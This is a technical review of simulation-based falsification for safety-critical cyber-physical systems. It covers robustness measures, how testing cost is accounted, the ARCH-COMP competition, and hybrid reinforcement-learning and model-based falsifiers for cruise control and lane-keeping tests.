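# Combining learned and model-based methods to test safety-critical autonomous systems: what each contributes and costs

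## How simulation testing finds violations and how its cost is counted

Falsification tests a control system by having a program search for an input that makes the system violate a stated requirement. The input may be a sequence of throttle positions, the movements of other cars, or the angle at which an aircraft begins a manoeuvre. The system under test is the controller or vehicle being checked, and it usually runs in a simulator. An input counts as a counterexample once a run of the system under test itself confirms the violation.

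Engineers apply falsification mainly to cyber-physical systems, in which software controls something physical, such as a car, aircraft, robot or pacemaker. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021) explain why other methods fall short for these systems. Real-world trials can be too dangerous during development. Formal verification, which proves that no violation exists, has to consider every possible execution and often cannot handle large systems. Failures also unfold over time, so the search has to cover whole trajectories, and in a mature system the failing ones may be extremely rare. When falsification finds a violation, engineers have a concrete failure to study. Finding none makes them more confident in the system but does not prove it safe.

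Some falsification programs learn from earlier simulations which inputs come close to a violation. Others calculate a promising input from equations that describe the system. In a hybrid method, a learned component and a calculating one both shape the tests, in the hope of needing fewer simulations than either would alone. Evaluating a hybrid requires accounting for the number of simulations, the computation between them and the work done beforehand. It also requires measuring coverage, which is how much of the space of possible failures the counterexamples represent. Because a hybrid's success may come from only one component, the evaluation needs an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure what it contributed.

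### Robustness

A plain pass or fail gives a search nothing to go on until the moment it succeeds. Most falsification programs therefore work with robustness, a number giving the margin by which a run satisfies a requirement; below zero means violation. Engineers write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time, and compute the robustness of a run by rules that follow the structure of the formula. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard set, which includes these four:

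| Form of requirement | Robustness | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate: h ≥ 0 at time t | the value of h at time t | for "speed ≤ 120", 120 minus the speed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two robustness values | margins of 5 and 2 give 2 |
| Always A, from time a to time b | the lowest robustness of A in that window | the worst moment sets the value |
| Eventually A, from time a to time b | the highest robustness of A in that window | the best moment sets the value |

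Negation reverses the sign. Since the rules nest, they reduce even a long requirement to a single number, and falsification becomes a minimisation problem. Write M for the simulator, x₀ for the initial state, u for the input signal, φ for the requirement and ρ for robustness. The task is then to

minimise ρ(φ, M(x₀, u)) over all permitted x₀ and u,

and the search can stop at the first value below zero. The idea is well established. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011), in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, found on complex system models that guidance by robustness produced violations more consistently than uniform random sampling.

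The automatic transmission benchmark illustrates how robustness is calculated. It simulates a car with two inputs, throttle (0 to 100) and brake (0 to 325), and three outputs, vehicle speed, engine speed and gear. The car starts at rest. Requirement AT1 is that its speed stays at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds. The margin at each moment is 120 minus the speed. Because the limit must hold throughout, the robustness of a run is its lowest margin, which is 120 minus the peak speed in those 20 seconds.

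Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues describe each input to this car by ten numbers, seven throttle settings and three brake settings, evenly spaced over 50 seconds with smooth curves between them. With the brake off, full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards gives a peak speed of 119.6 inside the window and a robustness of about +0.4. The car passes 120 shortly after the window closes. Full throttle at all seven settings raises the peak to 120.2 and lowers the robustness to about −0.2, so the second input is a counterexample. A pass/fail check would have given the first input the same result as leaving the car parked, even though the first input brought the car close to 120.

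Robustness can also be a poor guide for the search. The minima and maxima in its definition give it kinks and local minima, where every small change to the input increases robustness even though a violation exists elsewhere. Several transmission requirements concern the gear, which takes only whole-number values, so their robustness has plateaus where changing the throttle has no effect on it.

Requirements that mix units create another difficulty. Under AT6a, if the engine speed stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the vehicle speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. The robustness of "if A then B" is the larger of −ρ(A) and ρ(B). Suppose the engine reaches 3,400 and the car reaches 40 within those 4 seconds. Then ρ(A) is −400, ρ(B) is −5, and the robustness is +400. The car has already gone too fast, but this doesn't affect the robustness until the engine speed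 falls almost to its limit. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) call this the scale problem in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, and one of the tools they compare is designed largely to avoid it.

### Learning agents and model-based falsifiers

A learning agent uses the results of earlier runs to choose better tests, often by reinforcement learning. In the transmission example, the agent would observe the state (vehicle speed, engine speed, gear) at regular intervals and choose an action, the throttle and brake for the next interval. It would then receive a reward, a number that rises as the run gets closer to a violation. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the function from states to actions, to raise the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Corso and colleagues note that testers typically set the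 reward to the negative of the cost they want to minimise, so an agent trained to maximise reward is a falsifier.

Such an agent needs no equations, and many of the algorithms require only a simulator that can reset and step forward in time. They also tolerate random events in the environment. But Corso and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning can be sample inefficient, meaning that it needs many runs to learn, and that its training procedures are complex and sometimes brittle. An untrained policy is little better than random testing, and if the reward arrives only at the end of a run, the agent has to work out over many runs which of its actions mattered. CRLFal, a reinforcement learning tool that entered the ARCH-COMP competition in 2026, eases the problem of late rewards by computing a reward from each partial run as it unfolds.

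A model-based falsifier starts from the other end. It takes equations for the system and solves for an input that should cause a violation. Suppose an engineer models the car by

dv/dt = 9.6u − 0.05v,

where v is the speed and u the throttle as a fraction of its maximum. More throttle at any moment means more speed at every later moment, so the worst input is full throttle throughout. The equation then predicts a speed of 192 × (1 − e⁻¹), or about 121.4, after 20 seconds. That is a robustness of −1.4, and the engineer has not yet run the simulator once.

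If the true drag coefficient is 0.052 instead of 0.05, the real car reaches only 119.4 and satisfies the requirement by 0.6. The 4% error in one coefficient has produced a spurious counterexample, an input that violates the requirement on a model but not on the system under test. Errors in real equations are less simple, such as a missing gear change or delay, and software that contains a large neural network may have no usable equations at all. A model-based falsifier therefore still needs the simulator, at least to confirm its counterexamples.

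The two methods have different enough weaknesses to make combining them attractive. In one combination, the equations supply a rough input, and the agent learns from real runs how to adjust it. This leaves the agent less to learn, provided that the equations point in roughly the right direction. An agent can also supply starting tests for another search procedure to refine. The gain then depends on how much the better start shortens the second search.

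A team can also search for violations in a fast simulator before using a slow one. In *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles* (2025), one full simulation of a drone took over 24 seconds to reach the faulty condition, while a reduced model that kept only the behaviour relevant to the requirement ran in under half a second. Almost fifty reduced runs therefore fit into the time of one full run, but they help only if failures in the reduced model tend to occur in the full one too.

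When nobody has written down equations for the system under test, a program can fit a model to simulation data and search that model for violations instead. This learned model is called a surrogate, and it takes less computation to run than the system. *ARCH-COMP 2025* (2025), the competition's previous report, describes one such tool, FReaK. It fits a linear model to a few runs, computes the least robust trajectory that the model allows, and tries the corresponding input on the system under test. If the violation is spurious, FReaK adds the new run to the data and refits the model. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) follows a similar plan with learned differential equations. Its definitions allow a trajectory to come from an optimal control problem, a simulation of the surrogate or an experiment on the system under test,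 but only the experiment can confirm a counterexample.

### Runs, seconds and setup

Uniform random testing is the natural yardstick, because it needs neither training nor equations. If each random run violates the requirement with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of runs up to the first violation is 1/p. For p = 0.001 that is 1,000 runs, but an average leaves plenty of room for bad luck. The chance of at least one violation in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 95% chance requires

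n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

or about 3,000 runs. At 24 seconds each, 3,000 runs take 20 hours. Some industrial models need hours for a single simulation, and at one hour per run the same search would last 125 days.

By the same formula, n runs without a violation rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure probabilities above roughly 3/n. In the competition, random testing has made ten attempts of 1,500 runs each on AT1 without finding a violation, so its chance of success per run is very probably below 1 in 5,000. Holding the throttle down is enough to violate this requirement, but random inputs almost never keep the throttle high for long enough.

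The number of runs of the system under test needed to find a counterexample is the simulation count, and most papers on falsification lead with it. A fuller account of cost has three more terms. Let N be the simulation count, t the time for one simulation, a the time to propose one test, and S the setup cost: training, data collection and modelling done before or outside the counted simulations. The total is

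C = N(t + a) + S.

Take two methods. Method 1 needs fewer runs but more computation, so that N₁ < N₂ while a₁ > a₂. Setting the two totals equal and solving for t gives the simulation time above which method 1 is the cheaper:

t* = (N₁a₁ − N₂a₂ + S₁ − S₂) / (N₂ − N₁).

The numerator is the extra computation method 1 needs, and the denominator is the number of simulations it saves. If the numerator is negative, method 1 takes less computation in total, however fast the simulator is.

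Proposal times vary widely. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a large language model to propose each test for the transmission. One round took an average of 4.4 seconds with the fastest of their three models and 81.8 seconds with the slowest. These times include the simulation, so they somewhat overstate the time spent proposing. If one method needs 10 runs and takes 81.8 seconds per proposal, while another needs 100 runs and proposes tests almost instantly, t* is 818/90, or about 9 seconds. On the full drone simulation, which takes 24 seconds a run, the first method finishes in about 18 minutes and the second in 40. On the half-second reduced model, the first takes nearly 14 minutes and the second 50 seconds. If the first method used the 4.4-second model instead, t* would drop to about half a second.

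Setup also raises the threshold. In the first comparison, an hour of training raises t* from 9 seconds to 49. If the same training serves ten requirements, each accounts for six minutes of it, and t* falls to 13 seconds. Setup that consists of simulations takes longer as t grows, so those runs belong in N₁. If they bring N₁ up to N₂, the method can't save time on its first requirement, however slow the simulator is.

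Published counts often omit the work done before the search begins. *ARCH-COMP 2023* (Menghi et al., 2023) states that the figures for NNFal, which searches a neural network trained on simulation data, exclude both the simulations that produced the data and the training time, on the grounds that these are one-time efforts. That is reasonable for a team that will check dozens of requirements on one vehicle, but for a single requirement it may leave out most of the work. Human labour is even harder to count. For example, the engineers behind another tool, ATheNA, reverse-engineered each competition model to write its search objective by hand.

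### The ARCH-COMP protocol

Much of the evidence about simulation counts comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition for tools that test or verify systems combining continuous motion with discrete switching. Its falsification category includes models of the transmission, a fuel controller, a line of cars following one another, an F-16's ground collision avoidance system and several other systems. Eight tools took part in 2026.

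Each tool makes 10 attempts at each requirement because most of the algorithms involve chance. Each attempt may use up to 1,500 simulations. The organisers report the falsification rate (the share of attempts that find a counterexample within this budget) and the mean and median number of simulations over the successful attempts only. In the free input format, participants choose how to describe the input signals. In the fixed format, the organisers set the description, for instance as values that may change at most every five seconds. How the inputs are described can matter more than the algorithm. On one of the gear requirements, random testing succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts under the free format and in all 10 under the fixed format.

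Until 2021 the tools made 50 attempts with a cap of 300 simulations. Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues (2022), in *ARCH-COMP 2022 Category Report*, removed the cap to better measure how hard the benchmarks were, and cut the attempts to 10 to limit the total running time. The cap of 1,500 was in place by 2023. With only 10 attempts, a tool that succeeds every time could still have a true success rate as low as 74%, at 95% confidence.

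Averaging over successes alone makes the same tester look more efficient under a stricter cap. The random tester with p = 0.001 has a true mean of 1,000 runs. Under a cap of 1,500, it succeeds in about 78% of attempts, and the mean over those successes is about 570. Under the earlier cap of 300, it succeeds in 26%, with a mean of about 143, so it looks several times more efficient. Readers can correct much of this error by spreading the runs used in failed attempts over the successful ones. If r is the falsification rate, written as a fraction, and K is the cap, the corrected count is the reported mean plus K(1 − r)/r, which gives 1,000 for this tester under both caps.

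Participants run the experiments on their own machines and submit the inputs they found. Since the edition described in *ARCH-COMP 2021 Category Report* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2021), the organisers have independently rerun submitted inputs. The first round of checks exposed configuration errors and numerical discrepancies. Some disagreements are harmless. For example, one input kept the throttle angle below the 61.2-degree limit, but rounding in the exported file raised it to exactly 61.2, so the checker rejected the input.

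The competition does not rank tools by clock time because the machines and software versions differ, and in 2026 Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner. The organisers have tried to estimate computation indirectly, through the share of total time that a tool spends simulating, which should depend less on the machine. The 2022 data were too inconsistent to print, but Menghi et al. printed the shares for 2023, which are enough to apply the break-even rule to real tools. On AT6a with the fixed input format, OGAN, which trains two neural networks as it searches, needed 74.2 simulations on average and spent 60.4% of its time on them. ForeSee, which combines tree search with numerical optimisation, needed 104.8 simulations and spent 99.3% of its time on them. Both succeeded in all ten attempts.

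OGAN needs far fewer simulations than ForeSee but takes more total time. Dividing each tool's simulation count by the share of its running time spent simulating gives a total of about 123 for OGAN and 106 for ForeSee, in units of one transmission simulation. OGAN would become faster than ForeSee on a model that took about 1.6 times as long to simulate, if the counts stayed the same and the different machines did not distort the shares too much. The 2026 report gives such shares for only one algorithm, but Khandait and colleagues intend to reintroduce the measure for all tools once they have formalised its definition.

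## A reinforcement learner paired with a model-based falsifier for cruise control

Adaptive cruise control holds the driver's chosen speed and slows the car when a slower vehicle appears ahead. It is a convenient first case for a hybrid method because a few equations describe two cars in one lane reasonably well, but the real control software may still behave differently from any simple model. In *Learning to falsify automated driving vehicles with prior knowledge*, Favrin, Nenchev and Cenedese (2021) made an early direct comparison of a learning agent alone, a model-based falsifier alone, and the two together on this problem. The team, from BMW and the University of Padua, first presented the work at a 2020 conference.

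The paper reports that learning with prior knowledge found a more severe and less obvious collision than either method alone. The experiments show that prior knowledge about how cars move helped the learning agent, but they do not separate the contribution of the model-based falsifier from that of a much simpler filter on starting conditions.

### The requirement and the learning agent

The host vehicle carries the controller and follows a lead vehicle. When the road ahead is clear enough, the host must eventually reach the driver's chosen speed. Otherwise it must settle at a chosen time headway, which is the distance to the lead divided by the host's speed, and the headway must never leave its permitted range. The host's acceleration must also stay between −3.5 and 2 m/s², the limits in the international standard for cruise control. Favrin and colleagues wrote these requirements as one temporal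 logic formula and computed its robustness for each 30-second simulated drive.

A test consists of the host's starting speed, the starting distance and five periods of constant acceleration for the lead. The lead can brake at up to 0.8 g, or 7.9 m/s². The agent chooses the whole scenario before the run begins, unlike an agent that picks a new throttle setting every few seconds. After the run it receives a summary: the host's highest and lowest speed and acceleration, and its smallest headway. It also receives the reward

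R = exp(−ρ),

where ρ is the robustness. A robustness of +2 gives a reward of 0.14, zero gives 1, and −2 gives 7.4. The reward keeps growing after the requirement fails, so training pushes the agent towards severe violations and not just towards the first one. Far from a violation the reward is almost flat. Lowering the robustness from 10 to 8 raises the reward by only 0.0003, which leaves an untrained agent with little to learn from.

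The exponential also magnifies the scale problem that affects requirements with mixed units. The formula expresses the minimum headway as a limit on the host's speed, equal to the distance divided by the minimum headway. If that minimum is 1 second, a host doing 20 m/s at a distance of 15 m is 5 m/s too fast. Used directly as the exponent, this margin gives a reward of about 148, while exceeding an acceleration limit by 0.5 m/s² gives only 1.6. A higher reward can therefore reflect a different kind of violation rather than a more dangerous one.

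Favrin and colleagues trained the learner with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement learning algorithm for actions that vary continuously. DDPG trains two neural networks. The actor turns the observed state into an action, and the critic predicts the reward that will follow from a given state and action. Training fits the critic to the results of past runs, then adjusts the actor to raise the critic's prediction.

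### Excluding trivial violations

Many violations are useless to an engineer. If the host starts at high speed a few metres behind a slow lead, no controller can prevent the crash, and the crash reveals no fault in the software. Favrin and colleagues removed such starts with a calculation of stopping distances. A vehicle at speed v that brakes at a constant rate b stops after v²/(2b). In the worst case the lead brakes as hard as it can and the host does the same, so the starting gap d must satisfy

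d ≥ v_h²/(2b_h) − v_f²/(2b_f),

with h for the host and f for the vehicle in front. A host at 30 m/s braking at 3.5 m/s² needs 128.6 m. A lead at 25 m/s braking at 0.8 g needs 39.8 m. Any starting gap below about 89 m is therefore trivially unsafe. Comparing the two stopping points is enough here because the host has the weaker brakes. Once it starts to close on the lead, it keeps closing until it stops.

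When the agent proposes an unsafe start, the program replaces the scenario with the nearest one on the boundary of the inequality. With both speeds held fixed, a proposed gap of 60 m would become 89 m. A similar check can remove scenarios too short for the host to reach its chosen speed. For example, no software could bring a host from 2 m/s to 35 m/s in 30 seconds at a comfortable acceleration of 1 m/s².

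A test that starts on the boundary is severe, because if the lead brakes fully, only immediate full braking by the host prevents a collision. Even that does not satisfy the whole requirement, which also sets a minimum headway. In the last part of the stop, the distance left at host speed v is v²/7, so the headway is v/7 seconds and falls to zero as the host slows. With a minimum headway of 0.9 seconds, a perfect driver would violate the requirement below 6.3 m/s. An extra 1.4 m of starting gap would prevent this, but the projection does not add it, so some of the scenarios it produces are still trivial under the full requirement.

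Later work has looked for more general ways to tell faulty software from an impossible situation. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) describes AIProbe, a tool that uses a separate planner to look for a safe solution to the same scenario. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the planner found collision-free routes where agents with faulty models crashed, which showed that the crashes were avoidable. AIProbe's search requires a fully deterministic setting. Filtering also matters beyond cruise control. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) treats the balance between exposing failures and keeping scenarios plausible as the central challenge of adversarial search.

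### The model-based falsifier

The falsifier combines simple equations of motion for the two cars with a formula for the controller. For the controller, Favrin and colleagues chose the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard description of how drivers follow one another. In its usual form, it sets the host's acceleration to

u = a[1 − (v/v_d)^α − (d*/d)²],

d* = s₀ + vT + v(v − v_f)/(2√(ab)).

Here v_d is the desired speed, d the actual gap and d* the target gap. The other constants are the maximum acceleration a, comfortable braking b, desired headway T, standstill gap s₀ and a tuning exponent α. The first subtracted term reduces acceleration as the host nears its desired speed. The second makes the host brake when the gap is too small or closes too quickly.

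Suppose the host is travelling at 30 m/s, 89 m behind a lead travelling at 25 m/s. The desired speed is 35 m/s, the desired headway is 1.5 seconds, the standstill gap is 2 m, the exponent is 4, and a and b are both 2 m/s². The target gap d* is then 84.5 m, and the formula gives gentle braking of about 0.9 m/s². If the lead now brakes fully, the host needs about 1.2 seconds to reach full braking, and it hits the stopped lead at roughly 10 m/s. The starting state passed the safety check, but the controller caused a collision by braking too gently at first. This is a real counterexample, though an experienced test engineer would probably have tried it.

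The falsifier uses these equations to search for the scenario with the highest predicted reward among those that pass the safe-start check. Other model-based searches could be used instead. Favrin and colleagues mention the method that Koschi, Pek and colleagues present in *Computationally Efficient Safety Falsification of Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*. This method starts from unsafe states and searches backwards in time for lead-vehicle motions that cause a rear-end collision.

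### Learning the gap between model and system

In the combined method, a second agent learns where the model is wrong. Favrin and colleagues call it δ-ARLA, where ARLA stands for adversarial reinforcement learning agent. One round works as follows:

1. The falsifier computes its most promising scenario and predicts the resulting summary and reward.
2. The agent takes as input the difference between the observed and predicted summaries, and outputs a scenario.
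3. A fixed rule combines the two scenarios, and the safe-start check repairs the result if necessary.
4. The simulator runs the test, and the agent receives a reward that depends on both the real and the predicted result.

Writing R̂ for the predicted reward, the agent's reward is

R + max(0, R − R̂).

Suppose the model predicts a robustness of −1, so that R̂ is 2.7. If the real run has a robustness of −2, R is 7.4 and the agent receives 7.4 + 4.7 = 12.1. If the real robustness is only −0.5, the agent receives 1.6, with no bonus. When the model is exact, there is no bonus and the agent receives the original reward. Even when the model is completely wrong about a dangerous scenario, the bonus can't quite double the reward, because R̂ is always positive.

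The rule for combining the scenarios is less intuitive. Let â be the falsifier's new proposal, â′ its previous one and a the agent's output. The combined test is

â′ + (â′ − a) + (â′ − â).

For example, if the falsifier proposes a starting gap of 100 m in both rounds and the agent outputs 90 m, the test uses 110 m. If the falsifier's second proposal is 104 m instead, the test uses 106 m, so raising the proposal by 4 m shortens the tested gap by 4 m. Once the falsifier's proposal has settled, the agent can leave it unchanged only by outputting the same scenario. An untrained agent therefore starts by making an arbitrary change to the falsifier's test rather than a small correction. The agent can learn to work with this rule, but Favrin and colleagues neither derive it nor compare it with adding a correction to the falsifier's proposal.

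### The experiment and what it isolates

One simulation took 0.3 seconds on a laptop processor. Training the purely learning-based agent took 30 seconds per episode, so the 350 plotted episodes add up to almost three hours. The combined method converged in half the time. Adding only the projection to the learning agent gave higher rewards and steadier progress, with a learning curve similar to the combined method's.

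The best scenario from learning with prior knowledge led to a collision after about 16 seconds. The agent without prior knowledge and the falsifier without an agent both found the obvious scenario, in which the lead vehicle immediately brakes fully. Both earned a lower reward than the later collision. Favrin and colleagues do not say whether the later collision came from the projection alone or from the full combination.

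They also do not report the number of simulations before the first violation, the number per episode, or any repeated runs with different random seeds. If the 30 seconds per episode included the simulations, each episode could include at most 100. The 350 episodes could then mean anywhere from 350 to 35,000 simulations, which is too wide a range to judge sample efficiency. If each method was trained only once, it is also unclear whether the later collision was typical or lucky.

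The lack of a random baseline also matters. Favrin and colleagues suggest that finding such a situation would otherwise take several thousand kilometres of real or randomised simulated driving. At 30 m/s, a 30-second test covers 0.9 km, so 5,000 km would take about 5,600 tests. At 0.3 seconds each, those tests would take 28 minutes, much less than the learning agent's three hours or even half that time. By the earlier formula, the hybrid would save time only on a slower simulator, such as one that generates camera images, and only if it needs fewer runs.

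The correcting agent is even harder to credit because the model and the system under test differed so little. Both used the Intelligent Driver Model as the controller, and the simulated car differed from the falsifier's equations only by a friction term, so the agent had very little to correct. Favrin and colleagues call this difference small and say it explains the small deviation in reward.

The printed friction term does not fit that description. It multiplies the host's speed by 1.01 every 0.1 seconds, which accelerates the car by about 3 m/s² at 30 m/s and nearly cancels its strongest braking. Stopping from that speed would take about 380 m instead of 128.6 m, so a collision would be unavoidable from many starts that passed the safety check. Reversing the sign turns the term into a very strong drag and shortens the stopping distance to about 83 m. The most likely explanation is a misprint.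 But if the equation is correct as printed, the safe-start check used the wrong stopping distances, and the later collision may have been trivial.

If the model did differ only slightly from the simulator, a scenario with a high reward in the simulator should also have a high reward on the model. The model-only search therefore probably missed a better solution to the model's equations, which would explain why it didn't find the later collision. It used SHGO, a global optimiser, while the combined method used BFGS, which improves a starting guess by following the slope. Favrin and colleagues attribute the lower reward to the reward function's many local maxima. This is plausible, but it would mean the result compares search procedures and is not evidence of a learned correction. Running the later scenario once on the model's equations would show whether the model already predicted the collision.

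### Cleaner measurements of a learned correction

Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, measured the value of learning the gap more directly. They tested a simulated automated car as another vehicle cut in front of it. Two numbers described each scenario: the distance between the cars and the difference in their speeds. Their goal was to estimate the accident rate to a fixed precision, so their counts are not simulations to a first violation. A standard car-following model first picked out the scenarios that looked critical. The program then estimated the function

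f(x) = P(accident in x for the tested car) − P(accident in x for the model).

The program used Gaussian process regression, which fits a function to the tested points and estimates how uncertain the fit is elsewhere. The gap can jump from zero to one between neighbouring scenarios, so the program first classified scenarios by whether the model was likely to be right about them. It then chose each new test by how much that test was expected to improve the final estimate.

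The estimate needed 2,090 tests with the uncorrected model and 121 with the learned correction, including 100 to learn the correction. Over 100 repetitions, the corrected model needed an average of 121.44 tests, with a standard deviation of 18.46, and always needed fewer than the uncorrected model. Because both cases used the same final estimation procedure, the seventeenfold reduction can be credited to the learned correction. However, the problem had only 3,420 possible scenarios, so testing each one once would have taken only 64% more runs than the uncorrected method. Feng and colleagues leave scenarios with many more variables as an open problem.

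A correction also depends on tests where the model is wrong. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, warn that a search guided by one model will rarely test crashes that the model rules out, and may therefore underestimate the crash rate. They combine several models and adjust their weights as results come in. Their measure of the gap becomes infinite when a crash is possible but the combined model gives it zero probability, so it emphasizes such crashes far more than δ-ARLA's bonus does.

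*Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows how correcting a failure predictor can narrow its coverage. The study used neural networks to predict failures in two simulated multi-agent games and a two-legged walker, and retrained them on new test results. In a pursuit game with no purely random tests, the share of flagged scenarios that were real failures rose from 5.8% to 34.7% over 150,000 tests, but the share of all failures that the predictor flagged fell from 55.5% to 10%. When half the tests were random, the figures after the same number of tests were 15.4% and 42.2%.

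The same work also ablates a second method, which combines three existing predictors instead of retraining one. Its importance-sampling step weights each result to compensate for testing suspicious scenarios more often. Average precision measures, from 0 to 1, how well the method ranks failures above safe scenarios. Importance sampling raised it from 0.509 to 0.658 in a navigation game, but only from 0.222 to 0.223 on the walker. One of the three predictors had learned from the tested agent, so the method had a good predictor available from the start.

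### Separating the parts in cruise control

An experiment on cruise control needs a gap large enough to be worth learning, and actuation delay is a good candidate. After leaving BMW, Nenchev returned to the subject using formal verification in *One Stack, Diverse Vehicles* (2025). He cites the earlier study as an example of automatic counterexample search, and cautions that such methods may not scale to every automotive system and do not cover all operating conditions. His own method computes a set of states from which suitable control can keep the host vehicle safe for every permitted motion of the lead vehicle. It then checks whether the controller's code can ever let the system leave that set. This is a more thorough version of the stopping-distance inequality that includes delays and bounded disturbances.

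Nenchev checked two controllers on three hardware configurations, with delays of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 seconds. A conventional predictive controller passed at 0.1 and 0.2 seconds but failed at 0.4, while a neural network controller passed only at 0.1. The checks he timed took between 5 and 35 minutes each, plus up to half an hour to compute the safe set. The checks cover every state in the model, but a real car can behave differently from the model. At 30 m/s, a delay of 0.4 seconds adds 12 m to the stopping distance, which would give δ-ARLA a realistic error to correct.

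A test of the hybrid could vary this delay from zero to 0.4 seconds and leave it out of the falsifier's equations. Every version would use the same optimiser, scenario limits and simulation budget, with several dozen random seeds. Four comparisons would separate the parts:

| Comparison | Contribution measured |
|---|---|
| Random tests with and without the safe-start projection | the projection |
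| Learning agent against random tests, both with the projection | learning without the falsifier |
| Falsifier with random changes to its proposals against learning agent alone | the model's starting point |
| Falsifier with learned changes against falsifier with random changes | the learned correction |

The main result should be the number of simulations, including training runs, needed to find the first non-trivial violation. The experiment could also count the distinct kinds of collision each version finds. If δ-ARLA learns the gap, it should do no better than random changes when the delay is zero, and its advantage should grow with the delay. An equally large advantage at zero delay would mean that the agent is mainly helping the optimiser search the model.

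## A reinforcement learner that supplies starting tests to an evolutionary search

A learning agent can also finish its work before the search for violations begins, as in RIGAA, a tool described in *Reinforcement learning informed evolutionary search for autonomous systems testing* (Humeniuk, Khomh and Antoniol, 2023). Its agent learns to build difficult mazes or roads, using a reward that takes a fraction of a second to compute. The agent then supplies about 40% of the starting tests for a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly recombines and alters its best tests. Only the genetic algorithm runs the full simulator.

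In two hours, RIGAA found about a quarter more lane-keeping failures than the same search did when it started from random tests. But training the agent takes longer than the search itself. A plain search using the agent's quick-to-compute reward might have supplied equally good starting tests.

### Mazes and roads as sequences

One system under test is the Ant, a four-legged robot that crosses a 40 m by 40 m room in the physics simulator MuJoCo. RIGAA divides the room into 40 strips, each 1 m wide with one wall in it. Each wall is defined by its type (horizontal or vertical), position and length, so a table with 40 columns and three rows describes the whole maze. A maze is valid if a path connects the start to the goal.

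The other system under test is the BeamNG simulator's built-in driving agent, which has to keep a car in its lane. A road is a sequence of up to 30 segments, each either a straight of 5 to 50 m or a left or right turn of 5 to 85 degrees. For example, one road runs straight for 15 m, turns right by 60, 60 and 75 degrees, and runs straight for another 5 m. A road is invalid if it leaves the map, crosses itself or bends too sharply.

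The agent builds a test one column at a time, starting from a random first column. At each step after that, it observes the unfinished table and picks the three values of the next column, so a full maze takes 39 steps. An invalid maze or road ends the attempt with a penalty.

### The cheap reward

For mazes, the reward is mainly the length of the path from start to goal. A longer path usually has more turns and gives the robot more chances to fail, but the reward does not include anything about the Ant's legs or controller.

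For roads, a program drives a simple model of a car along the road and records its largest distance from the road points. With v for speed and θ for heading, the position changes in each time step Δt by

Δx = v cos(θ) Δt, Δy = v sin(θ) Δt,

and a simplified steering rule sets the heading from the nearest point on the road. Humeniuk and colleagues chose the model's constants so that its paths resembled those in the simulator's logs.

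The agent earns extra reward for improving on its previous step, for passing a fixed score, and for using a value it has not used before, such as a new turning angle. The last bonus encourages variety, as does a training setting that keeps some randomness in the agent's choices. When this setting was zero, the agent tended to repeat one sequence of actions.

The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, uses an actor and a critic, as DDPG does, and needs many steps. The road agent trained for 2.5 million steps at about 0.01 seconds each, which took roughly seven hours. If every step had required a 10-second run in BeamNG, training would have taken more than nine months.

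### From the agent to the genetic algorithm

The genetic algorithm is NSGA-II, a widely used method for searches with more than one goal. It runs every test in the simulator and gives it two scores. One is severity: how much of the car left the lane, or how little of its route the robot completed. The other is novelty, the average difference between the test and the five most severe tests so far. For two tests with n₁ and n₂ columns, of which s nearly match, the difference is

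D = 1 − s/(n₁ + n₂ − s).

Two mazes with 10 of their 40 walls in common differ by 1 − 10/70, or about 0.86.

NSGA-II does not add the two scores together. One test dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Tests that no other test dominates rank first, and the algorithm ranks the rest in successive layers. Within a layer it prefers tests whose scores lie far from those of their neighbours. Each generation then has four steps:

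1. **Selection.** Small random groups of tests compete to become parents, and the best-ranked test in each group wins.
2. **Crossover.** With probability 0.9, two parents swap all their columns after a randomly chosen point.
3. **Mutation.** With probability 0.4, the algorithm exchanges two columns of a test or changes one value, for example a turn from 40 to 70 degrees.
4. **Survival.** Parents and offspring compete for a fixed number of places, and the algorithm removes one of any pair that differs by less than 0.2.

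After supplying the starting tests, the agent plays no further part. Its tests affect the search only while they or their descendants remain in the population. In one case the agent introduced a maze pattern of mostly horizontal walls, and the genetic algorithm developed it into the most severe maze of the study.

### Results in the two simulators

Humeniuk and colleagues gave each search two hours and ran each method at least ten times. Plain NSGA-II differs from RIGAA only in that its first population is random, so comparing the two isolates the agent's effect.

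| Average over the final tests | Random search | NSGA-II | RIGAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant: severity | 3.23 | 6.95 | 8.19 |
| Ant: diversity | 0.982 | 0.924 | 0.919 |
| Car: severity | 0.310 | 0.807 | 0.906 |
| Car: diversity | 0.953 | 0.806 | 0.749 |

The paper's main claim is that RIGAA's test suites were 20% more effective for the Ant and 12.26% more effective for the car. For the Ant, the printed average severities of 6.95 and 8.19 give an improvement of about 18%. Severity there is one divided by the share of the route completed, so these averages correspond to stopping after 14% and 12% of the route, both early failures. For the car, severity is the share of the car's area outside the lane, and a run counts as a failure above 0.85. Average severity was just below that threshold for NSGA-II's tests and just above it for RIGAA's.

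The genetic algorithm produced most of the improvement over random search. Without the agent, it achieved 75% of RIGAA's gain in severity for the Ant and 83% for the car.

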